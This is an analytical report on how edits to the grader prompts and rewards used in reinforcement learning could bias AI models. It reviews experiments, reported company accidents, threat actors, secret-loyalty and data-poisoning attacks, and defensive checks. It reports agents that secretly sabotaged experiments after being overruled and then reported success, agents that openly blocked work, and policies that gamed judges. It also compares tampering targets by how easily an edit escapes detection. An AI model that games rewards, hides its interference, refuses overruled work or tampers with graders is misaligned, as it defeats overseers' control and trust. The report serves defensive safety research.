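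Most of the undeserved credit came from a few recurring mistakes: the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. These mistakes became more frequent during training, but their mix hardly changed, because the policy was getting better at earning credit through weaknesses the judge had from the start. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in the medical setting, although the researchers trained only one policy per configuration.

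The policy's own performance on HealthBench suffered when it was trained with the weak judge. Its score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316.

A stronger judge removed much of this problem but left another, which came from the text of the rubrics. The panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge over the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

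The rubrics help explain the direction of the change. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. As training went on, the policy satisfied more of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't change the weights and train again. Still, it suggests that a policy can learn to write worse answers even when the judge applies its criteria accurately, if those criteria leave something out. Deleting a few criteria about accuracy or brevity could therefore make a policy's answers worse, even if the prompt contains no misleading sentence.

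The direct evidence that the grader prompt matters in reinforcement learning is that Gunjal's group raised HealthBench scores by adding a rubric. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on scores from a rubric with a subtle, harmful edit. Ding and colleagues altered the rubric text, but they trained on fixed labels. CHERRL used reinforcement learning with the text unchanged.

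### Can scores carry a preference that the answers don't show?

The effects so far are visible in the answers, as padding, refusals or self-praise. Researchers studying "subliminal learning" investigate whether a model can pass on a trait through unrelated material. If a judge could pass on a trait through its verdicts alone, a reviewer could read every training answer and find nothing wrong.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closest to testing a changed prompt under GRPO. The policies were two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model. The researchers made it favour one animal, using its standing instructions in half of the experiments and extra training in the other half. They compared pairs of runs that differed only in the judge's favourite animal, measuring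 how likely each policy was to name either animal as its own favourite.

After 80 steps with 256 answers each, the policy had moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable settings, according to a statistical test that corrects for the number of comparisons. In nine of the 17, the judge's preference came only from its instructions. When the researchers gave both runs the average of the two judges' scores, the policies no longer differed in the two settings tested. The part of the score that depended on the animal made up only a few per cent of the variation in rewards, but it was consistent enough to affect the policy, as the arithmetic predicts.

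The effects were very small, typically changing the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names by about 7%. When the policies wrote answers, their choice of animal shifted in only two settings, by less than one percentage point, and chance could explain both shifts. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers produced similar results. In three of twelve settings, the policy's preferences on fixed questions moved towards the judge's by up to one percentage point, and on the main measure two of the twelve moved the other way.

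The effect also depended on a close match between judge and policy. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family or had 8 billion parameters. In one setting, a different sentence expressing the same preference removed the effect. Someone editing a prompt would therefore struggle to predict what the policy would learn, or even which direction it would move. Kim and Choi also used the probability that the judge itself would have written the list as the reward, whereas an ordinary judge scores quality.

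Preference labels carry less information than scores. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether they can still pass a shift in the judge on to the model trained on them. One copy of Qwen 2.5 7B continued number sequences, and a second copy, instructed to love a particular animal, served as judge. For each prompt, the researchers compared how probable five continuations were for the judge with and without that instruction. They labelled the continuation that the instruction favoured most as preferred and the one it favoured least as rejected.

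After training on up to 30,000 such pairs, the policy gave the chosen animal a higher probability than a control model did on 80% of test questions for cats and 96% for lions. With the labels reversed, the figures were 2% and 4%. Training had little effect for pandas, where the figures were 44% with the original labels and 28% with the reversed ones.

The result mostly disappeared when the judge worked more like an ordinary one. Magistrali and colleagues showed it two sequences, in both orders, and asked which it preferred. If the labels had passed on the judge's preference, the policy trained on them should have favoured the animal more often than the policy trained on reversed labels. It did so on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the effect, if anything, was reversed. A judge that had been trained to love the animal did better on lions and pandas but not on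 cats. The researchers call these tests preliminary. The tests do not support the idea that a sentence in a grader prompt can pass on a hidden preference through ordinary choices.

Someone who can choose the training pairs has more power than someone who can change only the judge's prompt, because the effect of a prompt change on the labels still depends on the judge. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a selection method that picked subsets of an ordinary preference dataset; training on them made several models more sycophantic or misaligned. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisoned 8% of the preference pairs for a small vision-language model. On two of three tasks, the planted behaviour was well established by the second pass through the data and remained through the fifth.

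### Does it take millions of episodes?

The experiments suggest that a small edit to a grader can affect the trained model after far fewer repetitions than the millions of episodes sometimes cited as a reason to take such edits seriously. Ding and colleagues changed their policies' behaviour with 20,000 labelled pairs, or 40,000 when they combined two domains. Each of Kim and Choi's runs had 20,480 episodes. Under Mahmoud's weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked less than halfway through a run of about 1.0 million episodes.

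CHERRL reports its results in steps, and the number of episodes depends on how many answers each step used. With 256 answers per step, as in Kim and Choi's runs, exploitation would have begun after roughly 17,000 to 122,000 episodes. With about 2,000, as in Mahmoud's, it would have begun after roughly 136,000 to 956,000. In either case, it would have begun within a million episodes in all six settings where it occurred.

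The total number of episodes can also overstate an edit's influence, because an edit acts only on answers that differ in the feature it rewards. A preference for brevity can affect almost every group of answers, but a preference for one company's products matters only where such products come up. If they come up in 0.5% of the 12,519 questions in Mahmoud's medical set, the preference affects about 63 questions and 5,000 of the million episodes. By the earlier arithmetic, 5,000 episodes could be enough to distinguish a tilt of 0.01 from random error if many of the answers mention the company. But the policy would learn from only about 63 questions, and nobody has tested whether such a preference would spread to new ones.

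A feature that the policy almost never produces may not appear during training. If the policy produces it once per million answers on average, a run of a million episodes has a 37% chance of never sampling it, however large the bonus. An edit to the grader prompt is therefore more likely to affect the model if it rewards something the policy already does occasionally, such as giving short answers, than if it rewards new behaviour.

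Longer training can also work against an attacker, because it gives the policy time to exaggerate the rewarded habit until people notice. Developers often follow one stage of training with others that use different rewards, which could weaken the shift. None of these experiments went on to train the affected policy with an unaltered judge, so it is unknown how much of the shift would survive.

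## Have faulty rewards gone unnoticed at AI companies?

Faulty rewards have gone unnoticed for long enough to affect several released models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described accidents in which a faulty reward or grader became part of training before anyone noticed. In the best-documented case, about four months passed between the first clear symptom and the fix. xAI has reported two unapproved changes to a prompt, but that prompt instructed a chatbot already in public use, and people noticed the effects quickly.

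### OpenAI's goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. A reward designed to encourage Nerdy's playful style also gave higher scores to answers with creature metaphors. OpenAI calls it only a "reward signal", which could mean a judge with a written prompt or a trained reward model.

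OpenAI needed two investigations to find the cause. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with them, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed especially alarming, and OpenAI didn't look again for a few months.

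By then GPT-5.4 was using the words even more, and staff noticed that they were concentrated in Nerdy responses. These made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward favoured the answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. OpenAI does not say how much higher those answers scored, so outsiders can't compare the difference with the bonuses that researchers deliberately added in the CHERRL experiments.

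OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions in other answers rose by nearly the same proportion during training. Such a rise can be almost invisible where a word was rare to begin with. A tenfold increase, for example, might take a word from 1% to 10% of Nerdy answers but only from 0.01% to 0.1% of ordinary ones.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse some model-written answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and its investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics.

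OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that told the model to leave such creatures out unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprinted the instruction.

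The goblin habit continued after the personality that had encouraged it was gone, which suggests that a shift can persist through further training. But the evidence is incomplete because OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own training still included the faulty reward.

The four months start at the first clear sighting, but OpenAI thinks the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The habit was also unusually easy to notice, because "goblin" is a rare word that a program can count and that employees found funny enough to report. A slight tendency to agree with users would have been harder to spot.

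### Graders that received the policy's private reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers scan it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. If a grader marks down any answer whose reasoning mentions cheating, the model being trained may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from graders. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card (the report it publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was continuing not to train on the chain of thought.

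Four months later, in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that it had broken this rule by accident. A technical error had passed the chain of thought to the reward code in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The error occurred in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, in office work, and in a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases the chain of thought also reached preference models, which are trained reward models.

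The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 in February, so the error was at least two months old when the company disclosed it. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it plausibly affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing the steps down.

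Before training, Anthropic screens tasks for loopholes and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. This screening caught numerous faults, but some faulty tasks still got through, and the company has not measured how well the screening works. Anthropic also monitors episodes during training. In a test on realistic examples of reward hacking, a key component of this monitoring detected about 90% of the examples often enough to raise a serious alarm. Among the examples it did not detect reliably was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it.

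This monitoring is meant to detect bad behaviour by the policy. But a policy can behave normally while the reward code receives text it shouldn't receive, so even a high detection rate gives little protection against this kind of fault.

The most detailed criticism came from *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). A separate, much smaller error had also affected Opus 4.6, exposing its reasoning to graders in under 0.01% of samples near the end of training. Anthropic found that error and described it in the model's system card. Redwood argued that the company should then have changed its process so that reasoning could not reach graders again. Instead, the larger error went unnoticed in the same model and carried over to Mythos Preview.

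Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that a fairly reliable check before training would have taken a couple of weeks. The arithmetic supports the first estimate. Suppose someone reads the exact input to the reward code for 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 look clean is

$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002$$

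If only 0.01% are affected, the same sample has about a 1% chance of including one. A small random sample can reveal a common fault but will usually miss a rare one. Reading a sample also helps only if the reader knows what should not be there. Redwood suspected that nobody at Anthropic was responsible for checking this across all the training tasks, though it described its account of what happened inside the company as speculation.

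Redwood did not take these errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's safety argument didn't depend much on the chain of thought. Commenters on the post disagreed about the harm. One argued that reasoning would be irrelevant to the reward in tasks with a checkable result. Another replied that a reward model would probably give a lower score to a stated plan to cheat, even if it was only meant to judge whether the policy had completed the task. Anthropic's mention of preference models lends some support to the second commenter, because anything in the text such models receive can affect their scores.

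According to the comments, the error also affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8, whose *System Card* (2026) is dated 28 May. These models may already have been in training when Anthropic found the error, as GPT-5.5 was when OpenAI traced the goblins to their cause.

### The same mistake at OpenAI

Redwood's post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping the chain of thought out of its rewards. OpenAI later disclosed that some of its graders had received the chain of thought too. The company had built a system to detect this fault automatically and found the cases by scanning past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for the released model GPT-5.4 Thinking.

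This is the documented accident closest to a faulty grader prompt, because the graders were language models. But the fault was in the material the graders received, not in their instructions.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. A separate test of how well the chain of thought reveals a model's behaviour gave fairly constant results throughout the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

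Redwood mostly agreed, but pointed out that prompt sensitivity limits the evidence. A grader with access to the reasoning and one without it agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly in wording. If two such wordings lead to different verdicts in 3% of cases, which Redwood considered plausible, the comparison can't rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of verdicts, so a real fault could go unnoticed. Redwood suggested measuring the average difference in reward directly and dividing it by the standard deviation of the rewards.

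The review also describes a fault that neither of OpenAI's tests would detect. Suppose the policy's reasoning mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those. That is 15 in every million episodes (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The policy might learn to omit such remarks without otherwise changing its reasoning. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

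Overall, Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Before the review appeared, OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft of its report and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood wrote that the evidence would still not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### The GPT-4o update

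An update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025 had been trained with a faulty mix of rewards, though most of its tests had looked good. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

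OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on both the reward and the trial.

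By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. OpenAI noticed the problem three days after release, but the new reward had already been through training and testing.

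### Unapproved edits to Grok's prompt

People at xAI deliberately edited the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a deployed chatbot receives with every conversation. These edits did not train the model, and reversing them was enough to remove their effect.

In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had expected the change to help and had not asked anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The prompt was public, and users found the new line. Babuschkin said xAI reversed the change as soon as they pointed it out.

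The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated matters. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the change unauthorised and acknowledged that it had bypassed its review process for prompts. xAI did not identify the person responsible.

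The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. But publishing prompts helps only if they match the ones in use, and in July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison noted that a line xAI blamed for a later series of antisemitic replies did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

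The May edit shows that a company can have a review process for prompts and still fail to stop an unauthorised change. The speed of its discovery is less informative about grader prompts, because a system prompt affects the next reply, which millions of people may see. An edited grader prompt changes scores inside the company, and the public can notice only after the company has trained a model on those scores and released it.

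### How long could a deliberate fault last?

The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted long enough for a faulty reward to affect more than one generation of models. This makes it plausible that a fault could go unnoticed inside a working company, which is the fifth step of an attack. But these few cases don't show how long detection usually takes. Companies can report only the faults they have found, so the known cases leave out any that are still undiscovered, which makes detection look faster than it is. The known cases also leave out most of the faults that companies fix before training, because those seldom become public, and this makes detection look slower than it is.

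A deliberate edit could last longer than an accident like the goblins, because someone who wanted to corrupt a model could avoid conspicuous words, choose a preference that the company's tests don't measure, and mislead colleagues who began to investigate.

However, planting a faulty reward deliberately is harder than creating one by accident, because an attacker needs it to change the model in a particular way. OpenAI designed its reward to encourage a playful style and did not foresee the goblins, even with full access to the model and its training. Someone trying to plant a specific habit would have to predict such side effects much better, or be able to test the edit by training models on it.

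Much of the delay in the goblin case came before anyone looked for the cause. OpenAI writes that the Nerdy reward "stood out immediately" once staff compared the training answers with and without creature words. The habit had lasted that long mainly because it seemed harmless when OpenAI first measured it.

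## Who could change a grader prompt, and why would they choose it?

The people and AI agents who already write or maintain a grader prompt could change it most easily. No company appears to have publicly reported a deliberate, harmful edit to one, so the evidence on who might try comes from general threat assessments for AI companies and a few experiments. This evidence suggests that editing a grader prompt could help someone make a model worse or bias its answers in some general way, but would be a poor way to give a model a hidden purpose.

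### People with access

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret changes to AI systems, considers four kinds of attacker: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups. It ranks states as the most likely because they have strong motives and large budgets. Terrorist groups would mostly have to plant material in public datasets, which would not give them access to a company's grading instructions. The report gives criminals low priority because tampering with a model pays less than theft or ransom.

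A staff member may already have permission to edit the file. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers and engineers work directly on training and attract less attention than executives. Executives, however, can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. An executive might not even have to edit the file, because colleagues asked to use different criteria would probably treat the request as a change of policy.

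Insiders risk prosecution, but Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has tested how the main US computer crime law applies to employees who use their legitimate access to corrupt a model. Intent would also be hard to prove if the only evidence were a few reworded criteria.

An outsider with an employee's stolen credentials could make the same edits but would know less about their effect. They would have to learn which prompts are in use, how the company validates them and what other rewards the model receives. They would also need labelled data to find edits like those of Ding's group. A state could fill some of these gaps by recruiting an employee.

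Suppliers of rubrics, or of training environments that combine tasks with graders, could choose harmful criteria before delivery, and the buyer's own edit history would then show nothing unusual. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of data from outside firms, and say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it. But a supplier's rubrics affect only the questions they come with, and the supplier may not know how the buyer will use the scores.

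### Prompt optimisers and AI agents

Someone who controls the examples or scores that an automatic prompt optimiser learns from could influence a grader prompt without permission to edit it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a chatbot's standing instructions. GPT-4.1 revised the instructions over 50 steps, and the researchers measured how often the chatbot then complied with harmful requests. With only harmful requests as examples and a helpfulness score as feedback, the compliance rate fell from 7% and stayed at or below 5%, because the optimiser made the instructions safer. When the feedback measured correctness alone, the rate rose from 8% to as much as 27%.

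False ratings hidden among the examples raised the peak from 7% to 30%, even though the attacker had no access to the real scores. With false ratings in a tenth of the data, the peak was 18%. Marking the suspect text, so that the optimiser did not mistake it for real feedback, limited the peak to 15%. Each peak is the worst of 50 steps, so chance inflates it a little. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a grader prompt. Feedback on a grader prompt would normally come from labelled answers, and corrupted labels could lead an honest optimiser to write a bad prompt.

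AI agents that write or maintain graders can change grader prompts directly. A misaligned agent might do so to pass its own goals to the next model. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models probably couldn't do this yet but might soon be able to.

Lynch and colleagues observed a simpler kind of interference in a simulated AI company. Each model, acting as the main research agent on a project, had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and then learned that its managers had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs. It hid the interference in 11 and told the team in the other eight. In the run that the researchers describe most fully, the training seemed to succeed, but the model never changed as intended. Gemini reported a routine success and admitted what it had done only when a colleague asked directly.

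Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention in one of its 20 runs, by making an unauthorised backup. The other ten models hid none in 200 runs, although many of them openly blocked or altered the work, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

These numbers don't rank the models reliably. The researchers refined the scenario against a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different dispute might have provoked other models. With only 20 runs, a model that never hid an intervention could still do so up to about 16% of the time. Gemini said in 12 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so suspicion of a test does not clearly explain the behaviour.

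None of the agents edited a grader prompt, but the experiment suggests a possible motive, similar to that of the Claude judges that mislabelled refusals they approved of. An agent that objected to a set of criteria might quietly weaken them. But steering a new model through its reward is harder than blocking one experiment, which takes a single act, because the agent has to predict well what the model will learn.

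### From a worse model to a secretly loyal one

The simplest aim is to make a rival's model worse, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage. They expect performance tests to reveal it fairly easily. In a separate essay, Banerjee adds that some damage may not show up on benchmarks, and that a lower score doesn't reveal its cause. Altered rubrics could make the damage harder to see if the rival also used them for testing. In the experiment by Mahmoud's group, a policy's rubric scores rose while its factual correctness fell.

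An attacker could instead want the model to spread a political bias or serve some other purpose. A grader prompt is reasonably well suited to this, because the judge can reward the same slant on many questions. Banerjee is not very worried about such bias, since testers can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects.

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular phrase or situation triggers it, which makes it harder to find. To plant one through a judge's scores, an attacker would need the trigger to appear in the training questions and the model being trained to respond, at least occasionally, in the way the attacker wants. Someone with access to only the grader prompt could not arrange either.

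The most ambitious aim is to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, known as the principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, urges technical researchers to prioritize the problem. Researchers have already trained open models to have simple loyalties that outside testers failed to detect. The research agenda classifies loyalties by the range of situations that activate them and by how freely the model chooses its actions. Existing experiments mainly cover the narrow cases. A model with the more dangerous kind of loyalty would look for opportunities in every situation and decide for itself how to use them.

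*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a follow-up to Banerjee's essay, names company leaders and states as the most worrying attackers. It sets three conditions for catastrophic harm:

- Training has to produce the intended loyalty, without a broader change that gives it away.
- The model has to hide the loyalty from its developer.
- The model has to be capable enough, and have enough access, to advance the principal's interests.

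The essay predicts that attackers will wait until AI systems can do AI research by themselves. A loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors, and the attacker would probably have an automated researcher do the technical work. Until then, the loyalty would have to survive any later training. If this is right, a person editing a grader prompt by hand is unlikely to cause the worst outcome, although an automated researcher might still use grader prompts.

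Sceptics can point to several difficulties for the attacker. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* compares planted loyalties with harmful goals that arise by accident. An attacker has to enter a system controlled by the developer, who then has a chance to block the change or find traces of it. The threat of punishment can also deter attackers, who have careers and freedom to lose. And they have to solve a version of the alignment problem, because they need to give the model one exact goal and be confident that it worked.

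That last difficulty seems especially serious for grader prompts, as OpenAI's goblins suggest. In response, the follow-up to Banerjee's essay points to two experiments in which planted loyalties behaved as intended and did not spill over into other behaviour. But the researchers in those experiments chose the training data themselves, which gave them more precise control than a judge's scores would.

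Defenders also know roughly what to look for, whereas someone searching for an accidental goal has no list of candidates. The same essay estimates that about 25 principals are worth checking first, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training.

Even a real preference for one person would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), researchers placed eight leading models in simulated companies and found that the models' recommendations favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being told to. Grok has looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that this may have emerged because serving the company's head was a good way to earn reward. If models often develop such loyalties by accident, a deliberate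 one would be easier to pass off as accidental.

### Other ways to tamper with training

An attacker who could choose a target would compare the grader prompt with the training data, the code that calculates rewards, and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The entries on legitimate edits are rough because companies don't publish how often they change these files.

| Target | Size of a harmful change | Legitimate edits | Readability | Reach |
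|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader prompt | a few sentences | frequent | plain prose | answers scored under that prompt |
| Training data | 250 documents in one experiment | constant additions | readable in samples, too large to read in full | anything the model can learn, including triggers |
| Reward code | possibly a few lines | frequent while tasks are in development | readable by programmers | answers scored by that code |
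| Weights | from some of the numbers to the whole file | constant in training, none in a finished version | unreadable | the whole model, immediately |

Poisoned data has the strongest experimental support. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need 287 million tokens, still only 0.00029% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion. Outsiders can put such text on public websites, but they can't be sure that the developer will use it or that its effect will survive later training.

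Someone who can reach the private data used in the later stages of training has more control. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the method and the planted behaviour. No comparable result exists for grader prompts.

Reward code can apply a narrow rule exactly, while a prompt's effect depends on how the judge interprets it. A programmer who inspected the code would see the rule, but Anthropic's error shows that a fault in reward code can affect several models before anyone inspects it.

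Crude changes to weights are easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne note that setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and that adding random noise makes the model suddenly worse than its saved copies. They worry more that someone could replace the whole model with a poisoned version. A developer can catch this in a finished model by comparing its digital fingerprint with the approved one, but this doesn't work during training, because the fingerprint changes whenever the weights do.

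Someone who already has access to the grader prompt would therefore choose it mainly for convenience. An attacker who needs a trigger or a precise loyalty would do better to tamper with the training data.

### Why it may be a poor target

A colleague can read a grader prompt in a few minutes but may find it hard to recognise the harm in edits like those of Ding's group.

Other rewards also dilute the edit. In the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.05, a bonus of 0.1 raised a feature from 1% of answers to 6.9%. If the judge's score makes up only a quarter of the reward, the bonus falls to 0.025, and the feature's odds rise by a factor of only

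$$e^{0.025/0.05} = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$$

The feature would then appear in 1.6% of answers. Group relative policy optimisation can restore some of the lost influence when answers tie on the other rewards. Dilution also gives less protection in subjects such as medical advice, where the judge may be the only source of reward.

A harmful edit to a prompt is more likely to be noticed if several teams use the prompt. If each of 20 users had an independent 5% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one would notice would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Real users are less independent, since they may all trust the same benchmark result or run the prompt without opening it. A rubric for a single question may have no regular readers, although an edit to it would also have much less effect.

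Finally, the company tests the trained model before release. These tests are a serious obstacle to anyone who wants a broad change, because a preference broad enough to train easily will also show up in ordinary answers. Tests are less effective against narrow behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that testers who could only question a model had difficulty finding its planted loyalty, but that monitoring the training data could reveal it. However, this kind of narrow loyalty, which is the most likely to escape testing, is also the hardest to train into a model by changing a grader prompt.

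### What security frameworks cover

The best-known security framework for AI companies does not cover this kind of attack. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, defines five levels of protection against increasingly strong attackers, but considers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It describes protection against tampering as important and outside its scope.

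*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain them, so it also focuses on secrecy. Its central recommendation is to divide information among fewer people. Doing this with grader prompts would make them harder to steal but would also leave fewer colleagues to notice a bad edit.

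More recent proposals cover tampering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for defending against the most capable states. It covers the integrity of AI research software and of inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model, and a grader prompt could reasonably count as either. It also requires companies to screen outside data for hostile content, which could apply to purchased rubrics, though it describes reliable detection as an unsolved problem. This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and hardware. It treats misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat but has no measures designed specifically for it.

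The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers, in general terms, data integrity and the manipulation of models during training. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme against malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. This is a broader scope than that of RAND's 2024 report, of which Nevo was the lead author.

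Banerjee and Aarne write that tampering still has no framework equivalent to RAND's and propose that NIST, the US standards agency, develop one. Their report concentrates on poisoned data, but two of its concerns are relevant to grader prompts. One is that an attacker could replace or weaken the programs that filter training data, which, like graders, influence what a model learns. The other is whether users can verify that a developer trained a model on its published principles. Addressing these concerns would not necessarily protect the instructions that turn those principles into scores, so a company would have to add its grader prompts to the list of protected files itself.

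## Which checks would catch a harmful edit?

A developer could notice a harmful edit to a grader prompt when someone saves the new text, when the developer validates it, while the policy trains on the grader's scores, or when the finished model is tested. Researchers appear to have tried only three measures against deliberately altered grader prompts, and none removed more than a tenth of the largest loss in accuracy. The evidence for the other checks comes from related problems, such as ordinary reward hacking, or only from how the checks work.

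| Check | What it does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Version history, second-person approval | shows or blocks changes that nobody agreed to | recommended, effect not measured |
| Fingerprint stored with each reward | detects scores given under an unapproved text | recommended, effect not measured |
| Worked examples, voting judges, a second benchmark | reduce or expose a loss of accuracy | tested on altered prompts |
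| Replay of old and new prompts | shows which way verdicts move | calculation |
| Agent that reads training logs | detects a habit as it spreads | tested on planted biases |
| Rubric dropout | makes shortcuts harder to learn | tested on ordinary reward hacking |
| Audit of the trained model | looks for hidden behaviour | tested on models with planted behaviour |

### Before the prompt is in use

A version history records every saved change to a file, with its author, its date and the exact words that changed. Grader prompts can be kept in the same system programmers use for code. The history doesn't stop a harmful edit, but if a trained model later behaves oddly, staff need only examine the edits made before the behavior appeared. Reviewing edits is practical for general instructions but much less so for rubrics written for single questions. Mahmoud's group used 12,519 medical questions for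 training, and reading the rubrics at one a minute would take about 209 hours. If a model wrote the rubrics, a reviewer would do better to read the prompt that produced them and a random sample of the results.

Requiring a colleague to approve each new grader prompt before it goes into use would catch a change that one person makes without asking. But people can bypass a review process, as someone at xAI did with Grok's prompt, so the software has to enforce the rule by refusing any prompt that hasn't been approved.

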